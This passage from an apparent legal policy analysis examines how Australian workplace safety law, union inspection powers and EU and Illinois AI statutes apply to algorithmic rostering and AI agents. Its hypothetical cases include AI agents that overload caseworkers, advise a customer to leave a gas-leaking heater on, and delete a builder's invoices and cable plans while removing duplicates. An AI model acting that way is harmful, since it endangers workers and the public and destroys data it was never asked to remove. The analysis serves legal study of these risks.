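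Section 46 requires businesses with a duty over the same matter to consult, cooperate and coordinate with each other, so far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is an offence, and a company can be fined up to about $150,000 at 2025–26 rates. The labour-hire company knows how often its pickers are injured at the warehouse compared with other sites, and the warehouse operator has the scanner records. They may need both to see that the pace of work is causing the injuries.

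AI adds more businesses to this arrangement. One company may develop a general-purpose model, another may build rostering software on it, and a consultant may set the software up for the warehouse. Industry groups and safety professionals asked Safe Work Australia for more guidance on "increasingly complex contractual chains".

Section 46 binds only businesses that have a safety duty over the same matter. If the rostering supplier has no such duty, the section does not require it to warn the warehouse about an update, and the warehouse has to rely on its contract.

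### Whether software is plant

The Act places upstream duties on businesses that design, make, import, supply or install plant for workplaces. A designer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the plant is without risks to health and safety, and must carry out any testing this requires. A business that uses the plant can ask the designer for current information about its purpose, the test results and the conditions for using it safely. If target-setting software counts as plant, the warehouse operator could ask which pick rates and load weights the designer tested.

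Safe Work Australia says that designers of AI and digital technologies have these duties, but it does not explain which words in the model laws cover AI. As a policy body, it cannot settle the question. The Act says that plant "includes" machinery, equipment, appliances, containers, implements and tools, their components, and anything fitted or connected to them. It does not mention software.

There are good arguments for including software. The word "includes" leaves the list open, and people commonly call software a tool. The Act also aims to give people the highest level of protection that is reasonably practicable, which favours a broad reading. Safe Work Australia gives computers as an example of appliances, so a program installed on a computer could count as one of its components.

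But the rest of the Act treats plant as something physical. It refers to people who store, dismantle and dispose of plant, and every item in the definition is normally an object. Breaching these duties is a crime, so a court may hesitate to read the word more broadly. In 2026, the New South Wales Parliament also created a separate term, "digital work system", and used it to impose duties on businesses that use these systems, but it did not create a matching duty for designers.

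Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026) describes digital systems as a system of work, not just tools or equipment. This description makes it easier to hold the deployer responsible, because the primary duty covers systems of work. It doesn't help hold the designer responsible, because the designer's duty covers only plant, substances and structures.

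Victoria's safety statute defines plant more widely than the New South Wales statute does. According to OHS Reps' *3.5 Plant*, the Victorian definition includes anything "fitted, connected or related to" equipment. A program that sets targets for workers who use scanners is at least related to the scanners, so it could be plant in Melbourne but not in Sydney.

Even if a court accepted that software can be plant, some upstream duties would not fit software that runs on a supplier's own servers. Under the New South Wales Act, a supply occurs "on the passing of possession", and a business that opens a rostering service in a web browser never takes possession of it. Importing means bringing something into the state from outside Australia, a definition that is also hard to apply to a program that stays on a server in Oregon. The designer's duty does not have this problem because it does not depend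 on handing anything over.

| Product | Is it plant in New South Wales? | Who has an upstream duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that steers a forklift | Yes, as a component | The designer, maker, importer and supplier |
| A target-setting program installed on scanners | Probably, as a component or something connected | Probably the designer, and whoever supplies the scanners |
| A rostering service that runs on the supplier's servers | Doubtful | At most the designer and maker |
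| A general-purpose model that the rostering service uses over the internet | Very doubtful | At most the designer and maker, and only for some uses |

Section 19(2) could also impose a duty on developers. A company that makes rostering software is a PCBU, and its engineers' work could endanger people at its customers' workplaces. Those people would be "other persons" whom the company must protect, whether or not its software is plant. The wording supports this argument, but a court might read the section more narrowly, because such a broad duty would leave much less need for the separate duties on designers and suppliers.

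Western Australia places an additional duty on businesses that provide health and safety services, so an upstream duty can apply without a physical product. The duty might cover a company that sells AI fatigue monitoring as a service, but would not obviously cover ordinary rostering software. Safe Work Australia heard mixed views on whether other governments should adopt it.

### Whether a general-purpose model is designed for work

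A developer's argument that it designed its model for general use and not for workplaces would largely fail in New South Wales, because the designer's duty there covers plant that "could reasonably be expected to be used" at a workplace. A developer that sells access to businesses clearly expects workplace use. Britain's upstream duty applies to articles designed for use at work, "whether exclusively or not", so a product can fall under it even if people also use it at home.

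The developer has a better argument about purpose. The duty in New South Wales mainly protects people when someone uses plant for a purpose it was designed for. A ladder has few purposes, but a general-purpose model can write emails, summarise contracts and plan night shifts. If the developer advertises it for planning rosters, that is plainly one of its purposes. If the developer's terms forbid that use, a business that ignores them will struggle to blame the developer for an exhausting roster.

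The Act's definition of "design" includes designing part of something and modifying an existing design. If software is plant, the company that turns the general model into a rostering product therefore has its own designer's duty. A deployer could also acquire this duty by modifying the design, which a hospital may do if it retrains a model on its own records or connects it to the system that controls its medicine cabinets. The hospital would then have to test the change as a designer and still protect its staff and patients as the user.

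### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU has written some learning software into its product safety law. Its Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, expressly including software. A company that sells software to stop a robot arm when someone comes too close therefore can't argue that only the arm is a product.

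The regulation has stricter rules for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers may check their own compliance for most machinery, but an independent body must take part in assessing these safety functions. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space and be able to record data about its safety decisions. People must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.

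Lawyers can still argue about what "self-evolving" means. It clearly covers a system that keeps learning on the factory floor, but may not cover one that finished learning before the manufacturer sold it. The second kind can also fail in ways its maker did not foresee, for example if its training data included no workers in wheelchairs.

Most management software falls outside the regulation. A program that tells warehouse pickers to work faster is not a machine and has no safety function, even if it leads to more injuries than a robot does. The regulation is most useful to workers near robots and automated vehicles, because it requires an outside check before these machines reach their workplace. Their employers must still assess the risks of using them.

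### Reaching a foreign developer

For physical machines, the importer's duty solves much of the problem of regulating foreign manufacturers. If a German company makes a press that crushes a worker's hand in Newcastle, the New South Wales regulator can take action against the Australian company that imported it. The importer must test the press or make sure someone else has. But when a business uses a foreign model over the internet, there may be no importer.

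The regulator could try to prosecute the developer directly. New South Wales criminal law can cover conduct elsewhere that has an effect in the state, so being overseas is not a complete defence. But the regulator would have to show that the model was "plant", obtain technical records and witnesses from abroad, and collect any fine. Enforcement would be easier if the developer had offices or assets in Australia.

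The regulator will usually find it quicker to make the local deployer change how it uses the model. That can protect people at one workplace, but the developer's other customers are still using a model with the same fault.

### Who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent cannot be a worker or a PCBU, because the Act applies both terms only to persons. It therefore owes nobody a safety duty, and its deployer is responsible for what it does.

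Intent does not matter for most breaches, but the most serious offences require gross negligence or recklessness. A prosecutor would look for evidence of either in what people at the company did, such as leaving an agent running after repeated warnings. An agent's unexpected mistake would not be enough on its own.

The following cases are hypothetical. They assume that the 2026 provisions on digital work systems have started.

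A child protection agency uses an AI agent to assign cases to its 30 caseworkers. The agency receives 180 new cases a month, an average of six per caseworker. The agent assigns 16 each to five caseworkers because they close cases quickly, and four each to everyone else. The average is still six, but those five now have a dangerous workload. Two of them are from a labour-hire company.

The agency must protect all 30 caseworkers under the older primary duty and under section 21A, which covers work allocation by digital systems. The labour-hire company also owes a duty to the two workers it supplied, and it must consult the agency about their workload. A child may suffer harm if an overloaded caseworker misses a visit, but only the older duty to other persons protects the child, because section 21A covers only workers.

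A hospital's AI agent might propose changes to prescriptions, each of which a pharmacist must approve. If the pharmacist reviews 400 in a seven-hour shift, each gets 63 seconds. The hospital must protect the pharmacist from the strain of working at this pace and patients from the mistakes it makes likely.

Section 21A probably also applies in the pharmacist's case, because the agent determines which reviews the pharmacist receives and when. Holding Redlich interprets "allocation" to include how much time a worker has to complete a task.

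The pharmacist must take reasonable care, so approving changes without looking at them could be a breach. But the hospital cannot pass its own duty to the pharmacist by calling the arrangement human oversight. It could limit the number of reviews per hour, let the pharmacist pause the agent, and stop the agent from proposing changes to the most dangerous medicines. The law also places more responsibility on the hospital through its maximum fines, which are about ten times higher for a company than for a worker.

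Suppose a customer tells a heating repair company's AI agent that they smell gas, and the agent advises leaving the heater on until a technician arrives on Monday. The older duty protects the customer as one of the "other persons" whom the company's work may put at risk. Section 21A does not apply, because the customer is not a worker and the risk does not come from allocating work.

The company might argue that section 19(2) covers only risks from "work carried out", and that only a person can carry out work. This seems a poor defence, because answering customers is part of the company's business whether an employee or an AI agent does it. The company could also have removed much of the risk cheaply by displaying the emergency number and having a person handle every message that mentioned gas. If the customer died and the company had been grossly negligent, it could be charged with industrial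 manslaughter, which carries a fine of up to $20 million.

The duties are harder to apply to the developer. Even if the model counted as "plant", the designer's duty mainly protects people at or near a workplace, and the customer was at home.

The link to work is also weaker when a company's chatbot gives bad medical advice to someone at home. The company is a PCBU, and the broad wording of section 19(2) might cover the advice. But regulators have asked Safe Work Australia to clarify how far they should investigate risks to other persons. Concerns were also raised in its review that people use safety law for problems with only a "tenuous link" to work. Consumer law is a more natural way to deal with an unsafe chatbot used at home.

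Suppose a surveying company gives an AI agent access to a builder's shared files. While removing duplicates, the agent deletes the builder's invoices, which cost $300,000 to reconstruct, but nobody is injured. The surveying company has no safety duty to prevent this loss, because safety duties protect people's health and safety, not a firm's property. The builder would have to rely on its contract or a private claim.

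The answer changes if the agent also deletes the plan that shows buried power cables. The builder's workers might dig into a cable, so the surveying company owes them the older duty to "other persons". It can breach that duty even if someone notices the missing plan in time. Section 21A does not protect these workers, because the surveying company's agent did not allocate their work. The builder also owes them a duty, and must stop the digging until it knows where the cables are.

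### The objection that deployers cannot control models they did not build

A council that buys an AI agent cannot inspect the model's training data or repair faults in the model. It may not even be able to reproduce a fault, because the agent can respond differently to the same request. Holding the council responsible could punish it for a decision that only the developer could have made differently. This objection is strongest for small organisations, which have no engineers and little bargaining power with a large supplier.

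Deployers decide whether to use a model, what to use it for, which systems it can access, how many people it affects and when to switch it off. For example, a heating company that did not build its customer service agent still chose to let that agent handle reports of gas leaks.

The law firm Holding Redlich applies similar reasoning to government agencies that can barely modify the systems they buy. In its view, these agencies must still be able to explain how a system works and why they configured it as they did. A supplier can help assess the risks, but there must be evidence that the agency itself considered them. If the supplier will not provide enough information for that, the agency may have to limit the system to harmless tasks or stop using it.

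The Act does not require duty holders to do the impossible, so a council that tested its agent carefully might have a good defence if an undetectable fault later hurt someone. That person would then lack the protection that a duty on the developer could have provided.

Relying on deployers is also wasteful. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same rostering service and each spends $5,000 testing a new version for dangerous schedules, for a total of $5 million. If the supplier could run those tests once for $200,000 and share the results, each business would only need to check how the new version affected its own workers.

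Some participants in the review of the model laws called for definitions in the regulations to be updated to reflect new technology. But the definition of plant used for upstream duties is in the Act, so parliaments would have to amend the Act itself. They could explicitly include software in the definition and make clear that providing access over the internet counts as supply. A foreign developer could still be hard to prosecute, but a local company that resold its model could no longer avoid the duty by keeping the software on a server.

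## Inspectors, union entry and enforcement

The fourth premise in the case for the safety route is that inspectors and workers can detect and correct breaches. Their legal powers are wide enough to do this for most management software. But regulators have rarely used those powers on an algorithm, and few inspectors specialise in psychosocial hazards. New South Wales has tried to partly address these weaknesses by letting union officials demand help with inspecting digital systems, a power that employers strongly oppose.

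### What inspectors can do

Under the Australian model laws, an inspector can:

- enter a workplace at any time, without notice or the owner's consent
- inspect anything there, make recordings and bring an expert to help
- require people to answer questions and hand over documents, including electronic records
- issue an improvement notice, which orders a business to fix a breach by a set date
- issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that involves a serious and imminent risk

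Inspectors in New South Wales can also issue on-the-spot fines (Cueto, 2026, *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses*). The regulator can prosecute serious breaches.

Managers must answer an inspector's questions even if the answers incriminate them, although a prosecutor generally can't use those answers against them. These rules make it easier for inspectors to find out who approved a target.

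A notice requires much less proof than a prosecution, because the inspector needs only a reasonable belief that the business is breaking the law or that the danger exists. SafeWork NSW used a notice to stop the University of Technology Sydney's restructure without showing that anyone had become ill. An improvement notice will usually suit software better than a prohibition notice, since a business can often change a setting without shutting down the system.

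### What health and safety representatives can do

The Commonwealth's version of the model Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) also gives powers to the representatives workers choose. A trained representative who reasonably believes that the business is breaching the Act can issue a provisional improvement notice requiring it to fix the problem. The representative must consult the business first, and Comcare's form for these notices, *Provisional Improvement Notice (PIN)* (2024), includes a declaration that they have done so.

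A business that disagrees with the notice has seven days to ask for a review. In Western Australia, an inspector then confirms, changes or cancels the notice. A confirmed notice has the same force as one issued by the inspector (WorkSafe WA, 2025). A representative at the warehouse could therefore issue a notice against the pick rate and, if the company contested it, get an inspector to examine the software.

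This can take a long time. In *Mr Darren Delany v Comcare, Australian Postal Corporation* (2024), a representative had issued two notices to Australia Post on 2 February 2024 over lifting and carrying at two sites. The Fair Work Commission decided the case on 13 December, more than ten months later. Rostering software could be updated several times in that period.

Representatives can also direct workers to stop unsafe work, and any worker can refuse it individually. Both powers apply only when an immediate or imminent hazard poses a serious risk. They would fit the case of the delivery driver whom the AI agent assigned to a sixth consecutive night shift, but would be harder to use against monitoring that wears people down over a year.

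### How an inspector would examine a rostering algorithm

In the home care example, the provider's software allows ten minutes for drives that take 17. An inspector could start with questions that Holding Redlich expects under section 21A: whether a digital system allocates work, whether the provider has assessed the system's effects on stress and fatigue, what controls the provider chose, and how it checks that they work. If the provider had no answers, the inspector could issue an improvement notice requiring an assessment.

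To find out whether the roster is dangerous, the inspector would need several kinds of records:

- the rosters the software produced, and the times at which visits actually began and ended
- the settings for travel time, breaks and lateness penalties, with the names of those who chose them
- risk assessments, notes of consultation with workers, and the supplier's instructions and update notices
- injury reports, sick leave and complaints

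The first set would reveal most of the problem. If workers finish nearly an hour late on most days, or finish on time only by cutting visits short, the roster is too full. Interviews would show what workers give up to keep to the roster. The inspector could learn this without reading any code.

The next step is to run the same day's roster again with accurate travel times, and the supplier's help would be useful here. Nine visits of 45 minutes with eight drives of 17 minutes take 541 minutes, or about nine hours. Eight visits with seven drives take 479 minutes, just under eight hours. The test would show both that the travel setting overloads workers and that removing one visit would fix the problem. The provider could still argue about cost, because its 60 workers would make 60 fewer visits a day in total and it would have to hire more people to cover them.

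The inspector could issue an improvement notice on this evidence. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the roster exposed workers to a risk and that the provider failed to take a reasonably practicable step to reduce it. Neither the notice nor a prosecution requires proof that the software injured a particular worker.

An AI agent that draws up rosters would be harder to examine. It might produce a different roster when the inspector repeats the request, and the supplier might already have replaced the version that caused the problem. The inspector would need a log of the agent's instructions, the data it used and the changes it made. The general duty doesn't expressly require a business to keep such a log, so the evidence may not exist when the inspector arrives. An improvement notice could require the business to keep a log from then on, but that would only help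 with later complaints.

### The union power to inspect digital work systems

In New South Wales, union officials who hold a WHS entry permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission can enter a workplace to look into a suspected safety breach. SafeWork NSW says permit holders can already inspect any work system relevant to the suspected breach, including a digital one. The 2026 Act also lets them require the business to help.

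This help matters because an official can look at an unguarded machine but can't open a rostering system without a login, or understand it without someone to explain the settings. Once the power starts, these rules will apply:

- The official must suspect a breach of the safety statute, and the digital work system must be relevant to it.
- The official must give at least 48 hours' and at most 14 days' notice before entering.
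- The business must provide "reasonable assistance to access and inspect" the system.
- The business does not have to help if doing so would break a Commonwealth or state law.
- A company that refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to $66,770, and an individual up to $13,310.
- The official must follow guidelines issued by SafeWork NSW.

The law firm Mallesons thinks officials cannot enter a workplace to inspect digital systems until guidelines cover that kind of workplace. SafeWork NSW disagrees, and its reading fits the text better, because the NSW Parliament applied the guidelines to the power to require assistance and left the older right of inspection unchanged. So an official could already ask to look at a roster on a supervisor's screen.

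SafeWork NSW holds two rounds of talks on the guidelines before the public consultation. In the first, it asks selected groups how businesses use digital systems, what risks these systems bring and what practical problems the new power might cause. In the second, it uses the answers to prepare a draft. The guidelines may cover everyone or only certain workers, types of work or workplaces, so hospitals and building sites could have different rules.

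The power's usefulness will depend on the guidelines, because the Act does not define reasonable assistance. Holding Redlich expects the guidelines to cover data logs, explanations of a system's logic and demonstrations of how it allocates work. For the home care provider, a demonstration and three months of visit times would be enough to show the missing travel time. The source code would probably be less useful, and a business that rents its software may not have a copy.

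If the two sides disagree, either can call in an inspector or take the dispute to the Industrial Relations Commission. Hamilton Locke's *NSW Government proposes new Digital Work System Duty to the WHS Act* suggests that the commission could order the business to put controls on the system. It could also find that the business failed to do something it should have done, which could lead to a prosecution. A union that used the power successfully might therefore get a dangerous roster changed without waiting for the regulator to take up the case.

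### The dispute over confidential data

The upper house passed the bill by 20 votes to 17, and most of the opposition concerned union access. The Business Council of Australia's *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace* warned that union officials could see internal emails, payroll files, health records and customer databases. The council, which represents large companies, credited opposition and minor parties with the notice period, the guidelines and the delayed start, but called the law "deeply flawed".

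In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, written for the employers' group Business NSW, Greenwood (2026) gives the example of builders who run their whole business through one online portal. An official who opened it to check a roster might also see the builder's profit margin on wages, or learn that an expensive concrete pour was due the next morning. A union could use either fact in a pay dispute. Greenwood wants the guidelines to require more than giving the official a password.

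Another worry is that officials will search without good grounds. In *NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026), the law firm Lander & Rogers warns that permit holders may need little basis to suspect a breach. It also warns that 48 hours may be too short to separate relevant data from information the business must keep confidential.

Daniel Mookhey, the state treasurer, answered that officials "cannot go on a fishing expedition" because the system must be relevant to the suspected breach. In SmartCompany's *The Debate Over NSW Workplace AI Oversight Laws, Explained* (2026), he also called the idea that officials would alter digital systems "fanciful". His concerns included platforms that direct drivers to make illegal U-turns or park in no-stopping zones. Investigating such a complaint would require the instructions the app sent on particular trips, not the company's payroll.

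Unions argue that they can't challenge a decision without seeing the data behind it. Nathan Hagarty, a Labor member, told the NSW Parliament that if an automated camera system wrongly flagged workers as suspicious, unions could demand the data that led to the accusation. Unions NSW's *New bill protects workers from AI excesses* says that businesses have "nothing to fear" if they use AI tools responsibly.

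Mookhey's answer deals with the search for a breach but only partly with the builder's portal, where the relevant roster may be on the same screen as the profit margin. A business need not give assistance that would break the law, so privacy law may protect employees' health records, but a profit margin is only commercially sensitive. The guidelines could solve this by letting the business export the roster or have its own employee operate the portal while the official watches. An official who suspected the export was incomplete could ask an inspector to check it.

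The objection about baseless searches is weaker. The threshold for suspicion has to be fairly low because inspections are meant to find out whether a breach has occurred. A member's account of repeated nine-hour days would be reasonable grounds for checking a roster, but not for reading a director's email. Australian safety law already penalises permit holders who misuse information they obtain.

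The Business Council's poll of 1,021 people found that only 5% thought unions should investigate workplace technology. A poll of 1,507 workers cited by Unions NSW found that 69% supported tougher regulation of AI, according to HRD's *NSW’s digital work laws spark fierce battle over AI*. Both results could be accurate, since someone may want stricter rules but prefer that government inspectors, rather than unions, enforce them.

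The entry power will reach some workplaces much more than others. Only about 13% of Australian employees belonged to a union in 2024. Officials can also enter workplaces where workers are eligible to join but haven't, but they are less likely to hear about a dangerous roster from workers who have had no previous contact with the union.

### Whether there are enough inspectors

The International Labour Organization has suggested one labour inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrialised countries. New South Wales has roughly 4.4 million workers, so it would need about 440 inspectors. It had between 300 and 400 safety inspectors in recent years, and Cueto reports that it added 51 in March 2026 as part of a $127.7 million investment in enforcement. That puts the state close to the benchmark. In the United States, OSHA has estimated that it and its state partners have about one inspector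 for every 70,000 workers.

The benchmark measures general inspection capacity, but examining software takes particular skills. Twenty of the 51 new inspectors specialise in psychosocial risks, or one for every 220,000 workers in the state. Holding Redlich says their work will include digital systems, but they will also handle bullying, harassment and trauma. If each of them examined two workplaces a week for 45 weeks a year, together they would reach 1,800 workplaces, in a state with roughly 300,000 businesses that employ people.

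SafeWork NSW can inspect only a small fraction of the businesses it regulates, so it has to choose well. The New South Wales Auditor-General found in February 2024 that it was poor at this. It lacked an effective, data-driven way to respond to emerging risks, and it had been slow to act on engineered stone dust, which can cause a fatal lung disease. Its main information system was more than 20 years old.

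These findings predate the new funding and SafeWork NSW's relaunch as a standalone agency in July 2025, so they may no longer describe the agency fairly. But a regulator with poor data would struggle to spot the risks of algorithmic management. If workers at 50 home care companies complained about rushed visits, it might treat the complaints as 50 separate staffing problems and miss that all the companies used the same rostering product.

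### Notices and prosecutions so far

SafeWork NSW has become more active on psychosocial hazards. In May and June 2026 its inspectors visited more than 200 workplaces and issued more than 80 improvement notices about these hazards, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *SafeWork NSW launches largest workplace psychological safety operation* (2026). In October it began a six-week operation, its largest on these hazards, which includes return visits to check whether businesses complied with the earlier notices. Psychosocial harm comes up in 20.5% of the requests for help it receives.

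The regulator also aims to check psychosocial safety on every visit to an organisation with 200 or more workers. These checks could bring many large employers that use management software to its attention, but only if inspectors ask what sets the workload as well as asking about bullying policies and counselling. Inspections also tend to change a company's procedures more readily than its staffing or working hours.

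Prosecutions are much rarer than notices. In October 2023 a Victorian court fined Court Services Victoria, which runs the state's courts, $379,157 over conditions at the Coroners Court. Staff there had faced traumatic material, heavy workloads and inappropriate behaviour for almost three years, and one took her own life. The organisation pleaded guilty to failing to identify and assess the risks properly. The case is a useful precedent for software because a business that never assesses its rostering system commits a similar failure.

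In late 2025 a court fined the Department of Defence $188,000 over a psychosocial risk in how it managed an employee's performance. Software that automatically issues warnings or starts disciplinary action could create a comparable risk. But people made the decisions in both cases, and both defendants were public bodies, so the fines mostly moved money from one part of government to another.

No safety regulator anywhere appears to have won a published conviction against a business over a management algorithm itself, though inspectors may have issued notices that never became public. Washington State's citations over Amazon's pace of work came close, but a judge dismissed them for lack of evidence. In 2021 Milan prosecutors announced €733 million in safety fines against four food delivery platforms. The case mainly concerned the platforms' failure to treat some 60,000 riders as workers entitled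 to safety protection, not how their algorithms set the pace of work.

Nearly twenty years ago, an inspector in Quebec dealt with the software more directly. The Healthy Work Campaign's *Government labor inspectors' role in protecting workers' mental health in Quebec* (2019) describes a food warehouse where workers took orders from a computerised voice through headsets. The system measured their productivity all day and beeped every ten seconds. The inspector, an ergonomist, had come to investigate muscle and joint pain, but two workers had also complained about their mental health.

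In 2006 and 2007 the inspector interviewed workers, met managers and union representatives, read documents and filmed six people at work. She found that they spent hours hearing only the voice, could make no decisions about their work and received constant reminders of their speed. She concluded that the monitoring was a risk to their mental health and recommended breaks from the technology, fewer interactions with the voice and continued checks on stress. Other changes removed the beeps and gave workers more say over how they organised their tasks.

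The managers first challenged the findings and then decided to act on them. Two other companies asked for similar evaluations, and the inspector reported that some employers were reconsidering plans to buy the technology. She achieved this under a general duty with no clause on software or psychosocial hazards. However, she issued only recommendations, and the managers might have resisted an order for longer. The outcome also depended on the inspector having training in ergonomics and time to watch people work.

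Australian warehouse workers have challenged a similar system mainly through employment disputes. Noack reports in *‘Orwellian’: Woolworths workers’ putting safety at risk under ‘punitive’ tracking system* that Woolworths, a supermarket chain, rates workers against an algorithm's prediction of how long each task should take. After the company introduced a new framework for enforcing these rates in early 2024, union members filed more than 2,200 individual disputes with the Fair Work Commission. According to OHS Reps' *Workers on strike over safety concerns*, the disputes brought no positive outcome, and more than 1,500 workers went on strike. A safety inspector could have examined the rates for the whole workforce in one investigation.

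The ACTU wants unions to be able to act against employers when a regulator is unable or unwilling to prosecute. This would help where a regulator lacks staff or interest, but a union would still need the kind of scanner records and expert evidence that Washington State's regulator struggled to turn into a convincing case.

### What data protection authorities have done

European privacy regulators have a stronger record against monitoring software. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, and Amazon appealed. The company's scanners recorded when a worker was inactive for ten minutes or more, paused for one to ten minutes, or scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed some real-time data to run its warehouses. It objected to measurements so precise that workers might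 have to justify every short break, and to how long Amazon kept the data.

The fine was more than a hundred times what Court Services Victoria paid. Regulators have also acted against smaller employers. In December 2024 CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for filming staff continuously and using software that logged their inactivity and took screenshots. In Britain, the Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure in February 2024 to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff.

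In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy, €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. This included processing by automated systems that assigned orders and blocked accounts.

Privacy regulators have an easier case to prove than safety regulators do. CNIL had to show that Amazon's scanners collected more data than the company needed, and it could do so from the system's design. A safety regulator would have to link the scanners to a health risk and identify a reasonably practicable way to reduce it.

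But a privacy decision may not make the work any safer. Amazon could stop recording ten-minute pauses and still expect the same number of items an hour, and pickers would be just as likely to hurt their backs. The safety duty covers the pick rate. European workers can use both privacy and safety law, while in Australia the exemption for some employee records makes privacy law much weaker and leaves more of the work to safety inspectors.

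### Stronger enforcement and narrower compensation

On 1 July 2026 New South Wales made its code on psychosocial hazards binding, along with its other codes. If an inspector finds that a call centre has ignored the code's advice on workload, the inspector can rely on that failure directly, and the call centre has to show that its own method is at least as good.

On the same day, compensation for psychological injury became harder to obtain. Workers can still claim for excessive work demands, but Cueto reports that they must now describe specific incidents, with dates and the people involved. If the employer disputes what happened, the Industrial Relations Commission must find that the incidents occurred before the claim can proceed.

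The government wanted to control costs. According to Cueto, the average psychological injury claim cost $288,542 in 2024–25, about twice the $146,000 it cost five years earlier, and the state expected employers' premiums to rise by 36% over three years without changes. The government argued for preventing harm through safety law while limiting what the insurance scheme pays afterwards.

The new rules for claims are poorly suited to harm from software. Suppose a warehouse's algorithm raises a picker's target by 2% a month. After a year the target is 27% higher, but no single increase looks like an incident, and a supervisor may never have been involved. The employer's records would show the date and size of each increase, while the picker may remember only that the work kept getting faster. An inspector can demand those records and order a lower target before the picker becomes ill. Without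 an inspection, the picker may be injured and have too little evidence to make a claim.

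## Safety duties compared with AI-specific statutes

Safety duties already bind most businesses that use AI at work, while many of the statutes written for AI have yet to take effect. The fifth premise, that AI-specific laws protect people at work later or less well, is therefore largely right about timing but much weaker about how well the laws protect people. An AI statute can require tests before a product goes on sale, bind the company that built it, and protect people such as job applicants, whom safety law barely covers.

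### Employment systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. In employment, high-risk systems include those intended for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring and evaluating workers, or allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits.

The warehouse's target-setting software would be high-risk under the Act if it uses AI to evaluate pickers. The home care roster probably would be too, because it gives the best shifts to workers with high punctuality scores. A roster that assigned visits only by location would probably not be high-risk, even if it exhausted the workers. The café manager's spreadsheet probably wouldn't be either, because the Act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. A safety duty applies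 to all four because it depends on the risk to workers, not on how the software works.

Most of the obligations fall on the "provider", usually the developer. Before selling a high-risk employment system, the provider must:

- identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them
- test the system and check the quality of its training data
- write technical documentation, and instructions for the businesses that will use the system
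- design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it keeps a log of its operation

Providers of employment systems assess their own compliance with the Act, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to check some safety functions that use machine learning.

Deployers have fewer obligations. An employer that deploys a system must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs for at least six months. It must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using the system. Workers have a right only to notice, so those who want a say in the decision must rely on other laws, such as the consultation rules in the Framework Directive.

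An employer that has reason to think a system endangers health even when people use it as instructed must suspend the system and tell the provider. This duty could help where the software is faulty. It would help less if a warehouse entered a dangerous target into software that worked as the provider intended. The Framework Directive covers the choice of target directly.

The ban on emotion recognition is simpler. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre that scored its employees' voices for cheerfulness would break this rule even if no employee objected. To act against the same scoring under a safety duty, an inspector would first have to connect it to a risk to health.

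The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for employment systems to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will generally not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A warehouse that bought its software in 2026 might therefore use it for years without being covered by these rules, while the Framework Directive would apply from the first day.

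### An Illinois law on automated employment decisions

Illinois took a narrower approach by adding AI to its existing discrimination law. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has expressly covered employers' use of AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. An employer breaks the law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground, such as race or age. Employers may not use ZIP codes as a substitute for a protected group, and they must tell employees that they use AI for these decisions.

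This law applies to the delivery roster that gave older drivers fewer daytime runs and cost them a few dollars a week. The drivers would not have to show that the roster affected their health or that anyone intended to discriminate. They could complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and seek compensation.

The same discrimination law does not protect pickers who all face the same dangerous target, because they are treated equally. It also binds employers, not the companies that develop their software, and does not require testing before use. An AI clause in a discrimination statute, like the AI clause that New South Wales added to its safety statute, makes clear that an older duty covers a new tool and keeps the limits of that duty.

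### Australia's change of course

Australia's federal government spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The guardrails would have placed basic obligations of fairness, accountability and transparency on both providers and deployers. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote in July 2026 that the consultation found existing laws inadequate, and that the government then dropped the proposal "with almost no explanation".

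The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. The government had also pledged $29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and support regulators, according to SBS's *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. Fraser considers that amount far too little for the work expected of the institute. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), tabled in April, said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

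This policy made safety law one of the main protections for workers, but the government did little to strengthen that law. In the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, six ministers listed workplace AI safety as a topic for a forum of government, employers and unions, but did not promise a bill on it.

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a promised law establishing a digital duty of care. It applies to online services, including social media, games and AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Providers must reduce the risk that users encounter seriously harmful material or conduct. They must also assess the risks in writing every year, Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

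The digital duty resembles a safety duty because the company has to look for risks before anyone is hurt. In July, Fraser had called the proposal a possible "bright spot" because a general duty could cover many uses of AI. So Fraser criticises the government because the existing general duties leave gaps and nobody had explained how its separate plans fitted together, not because Fraser objects to general duties.

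However, the new duty protects people as users of a service. It would be relevant when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to someone at home, a case that safety law covers poorly, but it would not normally help a home care worker whose roster leaves too little time to drive between clients.

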